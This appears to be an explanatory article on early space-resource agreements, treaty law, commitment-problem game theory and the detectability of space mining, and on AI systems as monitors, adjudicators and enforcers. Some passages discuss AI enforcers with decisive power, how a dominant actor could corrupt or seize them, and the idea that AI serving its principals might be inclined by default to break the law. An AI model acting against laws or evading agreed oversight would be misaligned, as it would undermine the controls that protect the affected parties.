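# Could AI verification and enforcement make early space agreements self-enforcing?

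## What early space agreements are and why AI might enforce them

An early space agreement is a rule or bargain about the use or division of space resources that states make before advanced AI greatly changes who holds power. These resources include lunar ice, asteroid metals and, above all, sunlight, nearly all of which now leaves the solar system unused. A few researchers argue that states should consider such agreements soon, and some of them propose that AI systems could enforce the agreements by watching for violations, ruling on them and punishing them. Nobody has built such a system.

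Suppose that the United States and China agree to split the resources of the solar system evenly. When they sign, neither knows which will get further with AI, and both prefer a guaranteed half to a gamble on everything or almost nothing. Some years later, one of them has AI systems that do most of its research and run most of its factories, and the factories build more factories. Its leaders conclude that they could take the other half too, and that nobody could stop them. Why would they keep the agreement?

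In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, discusses a US–China deal of this sort. He accepts that the winner would have a strong selfish reason to defect. States keep many agreements partly because they fear sanctions and damage to their reputation, but those threats mean little to a country that has outgrown all the others.

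The *AI transition* is the period in which AI takes over most research and production and the balance of power may shift quickly. Several authors expect it to involve an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up the work of making better AI systems. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to overrule all the others, and a *dominant actor* is a state, firm or coalition that has such a lead or is about to gain one. The trouble in the US–China case is a *commitment problem*. Both sides want the bargain, but it fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. A *self-enforcing agreement* would avoid this problem because each party would prefer to keep it at every stage, even with no higher authority to compel them.

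Space raises the stakes because the Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that a country or company could therefore turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent one by seizing unowned resources in space and outgrowing its rivals without military action. The billionfold figure is a physical limit, and how fast anyone could approach it is much less certain. But if the argument is right, the decisive violation of a space agreement could look like ordinary construction for a long time.

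### The rules that exist now

States already have one early space agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It remains the basic law of space, and both the United States and China are parties. Article II, in the text of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, prohibits national appropriation of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". So neither country could lawfully annex an asteroid, but lawyers disagree about whether a company may mine one and sell the metal. Forethought describes the line between lawful and unlawful private use as unclear, and US policy as very permissive towards private extraction.

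UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, summarises Article VI as making states responsible for national space activities, including those of non-governmental entities. A state therefore cannot escape the treaty by leaving the work to a private firm. But this assumes that governments can control their firms. If the dominant actor were a company stronger than its own government, other countries would have a legal complaint against a government that might be unable to make the company comply.

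Article XII, reprinted in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, is the closest the treaty comes to an inspection right. It opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable advance notice. It does not cover a factory or solar collector floating free in orbit. Visitors must also be able to reach the site, and their hosts know they are coming. Article XI requires parties to report on the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". In 2026, nearly sixty years after the treaty opened for signature, delegates at the United Nations were still working on a template for these reports and hoped to finish it at their next session.

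The treaty has no inspectorate. It makes states liable for damage that their space objects cause, but it sets no penalties for breaches, including breaches of Article II. Under Article XVI, any party may withdraw on one year's notice. Article IV forbids military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on celestial bodies, so stationing an armed force on the Moon to uphold a division of resources would probably require an amendment first.

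Talks on more specific rules are moving slowly. A working group of the UN space committee's Legal Subcommittee is drafting principles for the use of space resources. In July 2025 its chair and vice-chair circulated Freeland and Ahmed's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2025), with square brackets around wording that delegations had not yet agreed on. The bracketed wording included "exclusively" before "peaceful purposes", a restriction that the 1967 treaty already places on the Moon. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the group then planned a consolidated draft for early September 2026 and up to six further meetings from 24 September, aiming for consensus by 2027. Any principles it agrees on would be recommendations and would not be legally binding.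 At the same session, one delegation said that states need no further legally binding agreements on the fundamental issues in space.

Consensus on the principles is also uncertain. The Secure World Foundation, which follows space policy, reported that delegations at the full committee's June 2026 session could not agree on wording to replace a disputed term, because China and several others wanted to keep explicit references to developing countries. A separate working group, on the long-term sustainability of space activities, could not agree on its full work plan.

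Outside the UN, the United States has gathered partners around the Artemis Accords, non-binding bilateral agreements whose signatories affirm that extracting a space resource does not inherently amount to national appropriation. ChinaTalk's *Race for Space Law* recounts that China has responded to setbacks at the UN by building projects, including the International Lunar Research Station, which it leads with Russia. Freeman (2025) describes the two lunar programmes as the places where rival ideas of space governance are taking shape. The two countries in the opening example therefore share a 1967 treaty but have no agreed rule on how much either may take.

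### The agreements now under discussion

Proposals that go beyond the first lunar mines are recent. *How to Make the Future Better*, which collects several of them, dates from August 2025. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an international convention that would meet at the start of an intelligence explosion to draft treaties on subjects including space resources. Moorhouse's paper on early deals followed in March. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) presented AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a new scenario by six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario is a recommendation in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. A supplement on property in space mentions in passing the idea of putting a superintelligent enforcer aboard every craft that leaves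 for another star, which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) developed in August.

These sources are openly speculative essays and scenarios. The 2025 Forethought essay comes with a warning that its ideas are not deeply vetted and that many may prove misguided or even harmful. The agreements they describe fall into four broad kinds.

The most ambitious type of agreement would fix each party's share of future resources. In Moorhouse's version, two powers would agree on the division while neither knows who will come out ahead. The *AI 2040* supplement imagines tradable claims held by individuals and suggests releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, another 10% in a century, and another 10% in a millennium. The forum post *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticizes that scheme. It would bar people from selling their shares and leave most of space unallocated,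 with each shell of 1,000 light-years waiting for a later decision. The post also raises the more basic doubt that property rights may not survive the AI transition at all, which is another case of the commitment problem.

Fixed shares also require people to divide something they barely understand. *carving up the future*, another forum post, gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which agreed to partition the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent. England, France and the Netherlands were not part of the agreement and later colonised across the line anyway.

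A temporary ban requires less foresight. States could forbid owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources for a period, or require multilateral approval before anyone claims them. Forethought suggests that an agreement not to seize unclaimed resources in the near term would also lower the level at which an AI-driven industrial boom would plateau, by roughly nine orders of magnitude. A ban should also be easier to police than a division of resources, because any large mine or solar collector would break it, whereas checking a fifty-fifty split means measuring everything both sides have taken. Whoever is ahead loses the most from a ban and so has the most reason to let it lapse.

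Other rules would take effect only after a trigger. The 2025 essay from Forethought gives two examples, the start of an intelligence explosion and a space economy that reaches a hundredth of Earth's output. Governments that think such events improbable give up little by signing, which makes these rules attractive to negotiate but also a little suspect, because a state that never expected the rules to apply may balk once they do. Somebody must also decide when the trigger has occurred. MacAskill proposes leaving this to a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, with the United States committing in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month while the convention meets. He considers the objection that nobody could enforce the resulting treaties if the United States soon afterwards held all the power. He replies that the United States might keep them anyway, and that the treaties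 could include guarantees, such as making further AI development an international collaboration.

The last kind of agreement covers travel to other stars, which hold almost all the resources anyone could ever use. A new space law or treaty could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything found there. Or it could permit such journeys only after verification that their purpose is scientific. Forethought thinks an advocate might get such a clause adopted without much pushback, since negotiators regard the subject as remote. That seems plausible, though a clause that passes because nobody takes it seriously may have little force later. The nightwatchman proposal goes further and would allow departures only with an enforcer in place.

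### Four jobs for an enforcement system

Any agreement that a future dominant actor would like to break needs a system for monitoring compliance, judging violations and punishing them, and that system must be able to survive attack. A failure in any one of these can let a violator succeed.

*Verification* means gathering evidence on whether each party keeps the terms. States did this for nuclear arsenals with satellites and on-site inspections. Robotic industry spread across the solar system would produce far more evidence than human analysts could review, but AI could sift through it. AI might also let a party prove compliance without revealing compromising information, one of the hoped-for mechanisms in Forethought's early-deals paper. Sources disagree about how much monitoring could detect. The 2025 Forethought essay predicts that industrial growth will be easier to regulate than software,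 at least early on, because it takes time and visibly changes the physical world. Moorhouse worries that a party could secretly amass the technologies that matter most for a breakaway. Both could be right, in which case a system that monitored only mines and factories would miss the AI development that determines who can defect.

The parties then need a way to decide what the evidence shows, such as whether a fuel depot on an asteroid is a use of the asteroid or a disguised claim to it, or whether the intelligence explosion has begun. States could give such questions to an *AI adjudicator*, a system they authorise to find facts or decide a dispute under agreed rules. Moorhouse describes how two parties might choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, test it for fairness and rigour, and agree on the wording of the question in advance. But he has in mind private wagers between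 people who can mostly rely on courts. Two rival powers with the solar system at stake would have much more reason to tamper with the model or reject its ruling.

AI would change present practice most in how violations are punished. No court can force the United States or China to comply with a ruling. Moorhouse considers *self-commitment devices*, systems that a party builds to penalize itself or retaliate automatically, so that others believe its promises and threats. He also considers a *joint enforcer*, which the parties would build together and bind to the agreement rather than to any one of them. His version is an impartial, AI-controlled military strong enough to deter defection.

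These systems have to keep working while someone tries to break them. A dominant actor could use the AI that gave it dominance to blind the satellites, corrupt the adjudicator or seize the enforcer. Moorhouse observes that control of any enforcer strong enough to matter would become the most valuable prize in politics, and he hopes that joint design could make an AI enforcer's motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. Forethought's nightwatchman paper relies on the same hope. Its enforcer would hold a decisive strategic advantage in every colony, and the paper says it would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the enforcer would enforce only a narrow code.

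Nobody can yet give such a guarantee, and timing makes one harder to obtain. The kind of deal Moorhouse describes has to be made while neither side knows who will win, so the parties would have to rely on systems that he concedes would be relatively untested.

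## When an agreement holds without an outside enforcer

War destroys part of what two states are fighting over, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other because they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Or they may understand each other perfectly but face a commitment problem, like the one in the US–China case.

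In Fearon's model of preventive war, one state is about to become stronger and will then demand better terms, which the other will accept because fighting would be even worse. If the declining state foresees a large enough loss, compared with the harm a war would do it, it does better to attack while its chances are good. It may do so even if it expects no later attack, because it fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept". The rising state would promise restraint to avoid the war, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that the promise would be worthless once that state was dominant.

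How fast does power have to shift before bargaining fails? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives an exact condition. Two states divide a stream of benefits, and state 1 is growing stronger. To stop state 2 from attacking now, state 1 must offer it at least what it could get by fighting. State 1 can hand over everything in the current period. It cannot credibly promise away much of the future, though, because it will never settle for less than it could by then take by force. If its best credible offer is still too small, state 2 fights. In symbols, bargaining breaks down when

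δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state could secure for itself by fighting at time t, B is the value of everything there is to divide from then on, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the states put on the next period relative to this one. The left side measures how much power the rising state gains in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting. So peace fails when the shift in power in a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus.

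For very patient states, the condition depends only on how much the rising state's chance of victory will increase and what fraction of the prize a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, an increase of just over 25 percentage points is enough. If the odds are even today and an intelligence explosion will soon make one side certain to win, the condition holds unless war would destroy at least a third of the prize. This is a problem for space agreements, because a war on Earth would leave nearly all the sunlight and asteroids untouched. It does not necessarily make war likely, because leaders also care about their cities, and no share of the asteroid belt would make up for losing them.

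A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this reasoning to AI and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest that the losing side might act early with a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. They think a state can race without much risk of such an attack only if its rivals do not grasp what superintelligence would mean, if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals believe they can win. The last condition no longer holds once one side is clearly ahead.

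The historical evidence is suggestive but not decisive. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Fearon thinks Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans if anyone could have believed it. But he doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. Their objection may also apply to an attack on data centres. The attacker would gain time, but the other side would still know how to build them, and the two would face much the same bargain again a few years later.

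Space resources complicate an agreement because they are a source of power as well as the thing the parties are dividing. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell discusses a later model of such disputes in which the two sides never fight, provided that each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other just willing to give in. A space agreement could fail this way without a dramatic breach, as the parties peacefully renegotiated it until the weaker one had very little left.

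### Why the winner's incentive reverses

Forethought's paper on early deals assigns numbers to the US–China case. Each country now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000.

Moorhouse assumes that both states care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so he measures their utility with a base-10 logarithm. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4, 100 units are worth 2, and a single unit is worth 0. The gamble is therefore worth 2 on average, the same as a certain 100 units, while the deal guarantees 5,000. The deal is attractive only because the states are risk-averse. A state with linear utility, which values every unit equally, would slightly prefer the gamble, because it yields 5,000.5 units on average.

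For risk-averse states, an even split is better for both than a race as long as neither has more than about a 92.5% chance of winning. The split can still look better to both when they are somewhat overconfident. If each side believed it had a 90% chance, each would value the race at about 3,981 units, less than the 5,000 it would get from the split.

But the gains shrink as it becomes clearer who will win. At even odds, each side needs only 100 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 98% of the total as surplus. At 90–10 the surplus is 60%, and at 99–1 it is 9%. Moorhouse also proves that, in his model, the expected surplus never grows over time. Neither side can expect the odds to shift in its favour, because it would already have revised them. The odds will still move, though, and a move away from even odds removes more surplus than an equal move back would add. Both sides should therefore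 want to sign early, although the leader may need a larger share to sign rather than wait.

Negotiators might hold out anyway. Fearon's later paper, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that states have to settle the terms of a deal before they can enforce it, and that the longer they expect the deal to last, the more reason they have to bargain hard over it. This would apply especially to a permanent division of the solar system.

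Now suppose they do sign, and the United States wins. It can keep the agreement and have 5,000 units, worth 3.7 on Moorhouse's scale, or break it and have 10,000, worth 4. American preferences haven't changed since the signing, but walking away was then a gamble worth 2 and is now a near-certain 4. China wants the deal as much as it did before but can no longer enforce it.

However, the United States would gain only 0.3 by breaking the agreement, while China would lose 3.7. Because the gain is so small, a fairly small obstacle might be enough to prevent a breach, such as domestic opposition or officials who refuse to carry it out. But AI could remove some of these obstacles. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI systems built to do what their principals intend would by default have incentives to break the law, and that this would make it harder for anyone to commit credibly, before human-level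 AI, to how they will act after it.

### How likely punishment must be

Forethought's paper does not calculate how strong enforcement would have to be, but its example contains everything needed for a rough estimate. The arithmetic below extends Moorhouse's example and is not his own.

Let *p* be the *enforcement probability*: the chance that monitors detect a violation, that an adjudicator rules it a violation, and that a penalty follows which the violator cannot escape. A winner that breaks the deal gets 10,000 units if it escapes punishment, and some smaller amount F if it does not. It will keep the deal when

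p ≥ [u(10,000) − u(5,000)] / [u(10,000) − u(F)]

where u is the utility of a given amount. The top of the fraction is the temptation to cheat. The bottom is what punishment would take away from a successful cheat.

Suppose that punishment leaves the violator with 1 unit. Under logarithmic utility, the temptation is 0.3 and the potential loss is 4, so the probability of punishment, *p*, must be at least about 7.5%. This is the remainder of the 92.5% above because, for a winner, breaking an enforced deal amounts to repeating the original race with better odds, and a risk-averse state prefers half of everything unless its odds are better than 92.5%. Enforcement works by restoring some of the original uncertainty. Under linear utility, the probability of the same punishment must be about 50%.

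| What punishment leaves the violator | Minimum *p*, logarithmic utility | Minimum *p*, linear utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 7.5% | 50% |
| 10 units, its holdings at signing | 10% | 50% |
| 2,500 units | 50% | 67% |

The low values of *p* depend on penalties that ruin the violator. If the penalty leaves the violator with 2,500 units, half of its lawful share, *p* has to reach 50% even under logarithmic utility, although such a fine would be severe by ordinary standards. Penalties as large as those in the first two rows would have to come from something like the automated retaliation or joint enforcers that Moorhouse considers.

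They also depend on the winner being as cautious about gains as Moorhouse assumes. He notes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources more linearly, and a government that wanted to spread its way of life as widely as possible might do the same. A winner that keeps the deal also leaves its rival with 5,000 units and perhaps the means to challenge it later, and counting only the winner's own units leaves out the security it would gain by removing that threat. So 7.5% looks like the optimistic end of the range.

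Nobody knows what *p* a real system could achieve, but made-up numbers can illustrate how the parts combine. Suppose that monitors have an 80% chance of detecting a violation, that the adjudicator then has a 70% chance of ruling against the violator, and that the enforcer then has a 20% chance of surviving the violator's resistance and imposing the penalty. The product, *p*, is about 11%. If the penalty is ruinous, the deal holds under logarithmic utility but fails badly under linear utility.

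If a dominant actor cuts the enforcer's chance of success from 20% to 5%, the enforcement probability *p* drops to 2.8%, and the deal fails under both logarithmic and linear utility. Better monitoring would not make the deal hold, because even perfect detection and a perfect adjudicator would raise *p* only to 5%. With the original figures for detection and ruling, the enforcer would need at least a 13% chance of success under logarithmic utility and 89% under linear utility. Much of the technical work on verification improves the factors that are already high in this example, while the lowest is the chance that anyone can punish a state that has outgrown all the others.

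Multiplying the factors is valid only if each is the chance of success *given that the earlier steps worked*. Testing the sensors, the adjudicator and the enforcer separately and multiplying the results could give the wrong number, because the three may fail together. An actor able to break into the enforcer's computers can probably break into the monitoring network too, and if all three systems ran on related AI models, one flaw might disable them all. Averaged over all possible violators, the simple product is too low, because when one part works, the others are more likely to work too. But the agreement has to hold against a dominant actor in particular, and such an actor is the most likely to break all three at once. If it also halved the chances of detection and of an adverse ruling, the 2.8% would fall to 0.7%.

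The violator can also choose when to act, waiting for a satellite failure, a political crisis among the other parties or its own next advance in AI. An average *p* of 11% over fifty years therefore offers little protection if *p* falls to 2.8% for one week and a week is long enough to take over. The agreement holds only if *p* stays above the threshold whenever a decisive breach is possible.

Finally, a winner acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, since that might have ruined the plan. An enforcer would have the same difficulty, because to deter a dominant actor it has to show that it could survive an attack,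 and a convincing demonstration might also reveal what to hit.

### Growing in step

All of this assumes that a single large penalty must deter a single large temptation to break the agreement. Moorhouse suggests avoiding that situation through *iterative growth*, in which the two powers would expand in proportion, roughly keeping the balance they had agreed on. If one grew too fast or started grabbing resources, the other would retaliate while the dispute was still small.

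Game theorists would call this a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Moorhouse describes the condition for cooperation in words, but it is easy to derive. Let R be what a party gets in each period while both keep the agreement, T what it gets while it cheats and the other side has not yet responded, and P what it gets once retaliation has begun, with T greater than R and R greater than P. Let *k* be the number of periods between the start of the cheating and the start of the retaliation. A cheat receives T for *k* periods and P from then on. As a share of the value of the whole future, the first *k* periods count for 1 − δᵏ and everything after them counts for δᵏ. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP, which rearranges to

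δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose that honest growth yields 8 a year, cheating yields 10, and facing retaliation yields 4, with δ at 0.9. The right side is then one third, and cooperation holds if cheating is detected within ten years. If milder retaliation leaves the cheat with 7 a year, cooperation holds only if detection takes no more than three years.

The fraction has the same form as the one for *p*, because a late punishment deters less, much as an uncertain one does. When punishment is both late and uncertain, the two discounts multiply, and p × δᵏ has to exceed the fraction. For the 11% system from before, with a ruinous penalty, logarithmic utility and δ at 0.95 a year, the deal just holds if the penalty takes seven years to arrive and fails if it takes eight. Signals between stars could take that long by themselves.

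Moorhouse lists three requirements for iterative growth, each corresponding to part of the formula. One is that both parties' resources and strategic capabilities must be observable enough to keep *k* small. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, likewise counts the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions for reciprocity. The SALT and START treaties met this requirement for nuclear arsenals, which do not replicate themselves. A hidden self-replicating industry that doubled every month, however, would grow about 4,000-fold during a one-year lag.

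Katzke and Futerman emphasize observability. They argue that the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and will race only if it expects the other to. Verification could then prevent a race by reassuring both states. This seems plausible before anyone has won, since racing risks war, loss of control of the AI, and dangerous concentrations of power at home. The argument is less persuasive for the division of resources afterwards, because a winner that has come through those dangers already knows the loser is keeping its side of the deal and would still gain by cheating.

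The requirement most likely to fail is that no single defection can be decisive. The formula assumes that the victim can still retaliate after *k* periods. If the cheat uses that time to put itself beyond punishment, P is no longer low. Once P rises to R, the right side reaches 1, and only a party that values future payoffs as much as present ones can satisfy the condition. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. They cannot cooperate by threatening to retaliate next time, because the one who is shot will not be alive to do it.

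Iterative growth is meant to keep every step too small to be that shot. The side with the faster-growing economy would have to hold back or give away some of its gains. Fearon points out that a rising state can have a selfish reason to do this, since it may avoid a preventive attack, and that great powers acquiring territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains. An AI leader might share chips or software for the same reason, though it would have to share enough to keep the rival dangerous.

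Moorhouse makes a related suggestion, based on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each superpower remained vulnerable to the other. Two AI powers might likewise preserve some way of disabling each other's capabilities, at some loss to their own, so that either would need a much larger lead to gain from a breakout. This deters cheating only if the ability to disable survives a surprise attack. Otherwise, whoever uses it first wins, which gives each side a reason to strike first. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is stable when the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war.

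Both parties must also be patient, meaning that they value future payoffs highly (a high δ). Patience makes the threat of retaliation a stronger deterrent, which supports the agreement while the balance of power holds. But patience may hasten the agreement's collapse once one side expects to lose bargaining strength. The political scientist Tingley argues that the more such a side values the future, the more reason it has to choose a costly fight now.

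A patient state must also pay for its defences for as long as the agreement lasts. Powell shows that states may prefer to fight when deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once. The people deciding may also be less patient than their countries. In another of Powell's models, a faction in power chooses war over a settlement that would serve the state better, because winning would improve its own chances of staying in office.

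## Watching mining and construction beyond Earth

The 80% chance of detection in the last section's example was invented. The real chance would depend on what a violator was building, how large it was and where. *Space domain awareness*, the work of detecting, tracking and characterising objects and activities in space, today deals almost entirely with satellites near Earth. Nobody yet runs a commercial mine on the Moon or an asteroid, so estimates of how visible one would be have to rely on instruments built for other purposes.

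### From launch to shipment

Suppose a state promises not to mine asteroids, then sends a robotic mine to one. The launch is the hardest step to hide. Early-warning satellites can detect the infrared light from a rocket's exhaust from tens of thousands of kilometres away, and launch companies have to warn aircraft and ships in advance. But a launch reveals little about the cargo, and an industry that builds new machines from asteroid metal soon stops needing launches from Earth.

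Near Earth, radars and telescopes can follow the craft. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reports that surveillance networks were tracking about 47,360 objects on 2 November 2026, including most of the roughly 15,800 working satellites. ESA (2025) had reported about 40,000 tracked objects and 11,000 active satellites. Models suggest that about 68,450 objects larger than 10 cm are in orbit, so the catalogue covers at most about 70% of them. Mining equipment would be much bigger than 10 cm, but tracking an object is easier than finding out where it came from. In its annual report from May, ESA (2026) notes that better sensors have detected a lot of debris but haven't shown which events produced it.

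Most sensors that track objects in space work only out to geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation (AFRL's *Oracle Family of Systems*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet). *Cislunar* space, the region between Earth and the Moon, extends at least ten times as far and has more than a thousand times the volume. Glare from the Sun and Moon hides parts of it. Observers on Earth can never see the space behind the Moon (*Concurrent Space-Based Observer Placement and Scheduling for Cislunar Space Domain Awareness*, 2026). Objects elsewhere in the region are faint and move fast, so they blur in a long exposure. Some researchers instead combine many short exposures, shifting each along a possible path so that the object's light adds up (for example, *Quadratic shift-and-stack for Ground-Based Optical Detection of Faint Cislunar Objects*,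 2026).

Radar does not help much at these distances, because an echo weakens with the fourth power of the range. *CisLunarSense* (2026) models a sensor on Gateway, a station NASA has proposed for lunar orbit. The sensor would detect a one-metre object at 97 km and a five-metre rocket stage at somewhat over 200 km, a small fraction of the 384,000 km between Earth and the Moon. Telescopes in space can see farther. *Small-Body Science with the Nautilus Space Observatory* (2026) proposes five to eight half-metre telescopes that could, in good lighting, give several hours' warning before metre-sized rocks hit the Moon.

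The United States has built a satellite to practise tracking in this region but has not yet launched it. In February it was in storage in New Mexico after a booster fault had grounded its rocket, according to Aviation Week's *Space Force Readying Launch Of AFRL Cislunar SSA Satellite* (2026). Aviation Week's *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-'27* (2026) reports that the launch has since slipped from December 2026 to mid-2027. In November the US Space Force asked companies about up to five more satellites, to be ready by late 2029 and operating by 2031, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force eyes up to five cislunar satellites by 2029* (2026). Exame's *O plano dos EUA para ampliar a vigilância militar no espaço* (2026) adds that the government has not committed to buying any of them. China plans to put 30 small satellites near the Moon. It describes them as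 a scientific experiment, but experts cited in UA.News' *US Space Force plans cislunar technology requests* think they are for surveillance.

Once a mining craft is on its way to an asteroid, its radio signals may be the best way to track it. Radio amateurs have picked up signals from probes as far away as Mars. A craft that stayed silent or communicated by narrow laser beam would be much harder to follow, and AI makes silence more practical because the craft needs fewer instructions from Earth.

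Excavation is visible only from close by. The Hubble Space Telescope cannot make out anything on the Moon smaller than about 90 metres. At one *astronomical unit* (AU), the average distance between Earth and the Sun, the limit is about 36 km, so a kilometre-sized asteroid is just a point of light. From lunar orbit, NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter photographs the Moon at about half a metre per pixel, so a ten-metre pit would be 20 pixels wide and would stand out in a comparison with an earlier picture. But much of the Moon's ice lies in permanently shadowed craters, where the best available images are coarser. The OSIRIS-REx probe mapped the asteroid Bennu at 5 cm per pixel, but the great majority of asteroids have no spacecraft nearby to inspect them.

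Processing gives off heat and perhaps gas, which a spectrometer on a nearby craft could identify. Instruments at the plant could measure power use and the tonnage of rock going in. If the products travel to Earth orbit, ordinary tracking networks should detect the arriving cargo ships. But there may be no shipment to detect if the mine turns its metal into solar collectors or more mining machines on the spot.

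To establish a violation, analysts would have to connect the launch with the craft, the craft with its owner, and the activity with a rule that forbids it. Missing an early connection makes the later ones harder to establish, because a heat source on an asteroid is not much use as evidence if nobody knows who put it there.

### How visible is a factory's heat?

A plant that uses a lot of power has to get rid of a lot of heat. The following estimates of how conspicuous this would make it are original calculations, except where they are based on published detection distances for asteroids.

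An asteroid 1 km across at 2 AU from the Sun presents a disc of about 785,000 square metres to sunlight of about 340 watts per square metre, a quarter of the strength at Earth's distance. If the asteroid is dark, it absorbs and re-radiates about 270 MW. A 1 GW plant with its own power source, such as a nuclear reactor, would give off about four times as much heat as the asteroid. A 1 MW plant would add about 0.4% to the asteroid's heat.

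Nobody would notice a 0.4% difference from a distance. Many asteroids are so irregular in shape that their infrared brightness varies by tens of percent as they rotate. The sunlight an asteroid absorbs also changes by 0.4% whenever its distance from the Sun changes by 0.2%, which can happen within days on a typical orbit. Yet if heating a kilogram of rock enough to drive out its water takes about a megajoule, a 1 MW plant could process around 30,000 tonnes of rock a year. For comparison, ESA puts the total mass of all human-made objects now in Earth orbit at a little over 17,500 tonnes.

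Heat is therefore a late warning. A self-replicating plant that doubled every month, as in the last section's example, would grow from 1 MW to 1 GW in ten months. For perhaps half that time, its heat would be indistinguishable from the asteroid's normal variation.

Even the gigawatt plant might go unnoticed if nobody had measured the asteroid beforehand. Astronomers estimate an asteroid's size from its heat, then its reflectivity by comparing that size with its visible brightness. The plant's heat would make this one look 2.2 km across and about a fifth as reflective as it really is. If the real surface reflects 20% of sunlight, the asteroid would look like an ordinary dark one that reflects 4%. Its infrared colour could reveal the plant, since rock at 2 AU averages around −75°C and the radiators would probably run much hotter, but a violator could reduce that difference by building larger,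 cooler radiators.

It could also bury the plant and pump heat into the surrounding rock. At 1 MW this would warm the asteroid as a whole by only about 0.04 degrees a year, so this could work for decades, but at 1 GW the asteroid would warm by nearly 40 degrees a year. Solar power could also be hidden, because panels laid on the asteroid mostly divert sunlight that the rock would have absorbed anyway, and so add almost no heat. At 30% efficiency, panels covering the whole surface could supply up to about 80 MW, although they might change its colour. A gigawatt would need about 10 square kilometres of panels at that distance from the Sun, which is many times the asteroid's cross-section and would be conspicuous.

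An industrial plant floating free in space has no asteroid to hide its heat. We can compare its waste heat with the heat that natural asteroids give off. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) estimates how far away an infrared telescope on the Moon might first detect such asteroids.

| Plant's waste heat | Asteroid giving off as much heat at 1 AU from the Sun | Estimated first detection of such an asteroid |
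| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MW | 30 m across | 0.05 AU (7.5 million km) |
| 21 MW | 140 m across | 0.10 AU (15 million km) |
| 1.1 GW | 1 km across | 0.50 AU (75 million km) |

These distances are reference values that depend heavily on the telescope and the viewing angle, and they apply only loosely to factories, which are hotter than asteroids. A larger or colder telescope would detect objects farther away. NASA's NEO Surveyor, a half-metre infrared space telescope that the agency hopes to launch as early as 2027, should find most near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres. But anything 2 AU from the Sun is always at least 1 AU from Earth, beyond every distance in the table. Early operations in the asteroid belt would therefore be very hard to detect by their heat unless the parties also put telescopes there.

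### What AI adds

Much of monitoring is spotting small changes in large archives, which suits machine learning. Roberts (2024), in *Using AI for Better Space Governance*, notes that the US military's public catalogue holds fewer than ten orbit records for the first geosynchronous satellite's first year, but more than 600 from 2023 for each satellite launched to the same orbit in 2022. He argues that AI can already characterise satellite behaviour near Earth reliably enough for regulators to use.

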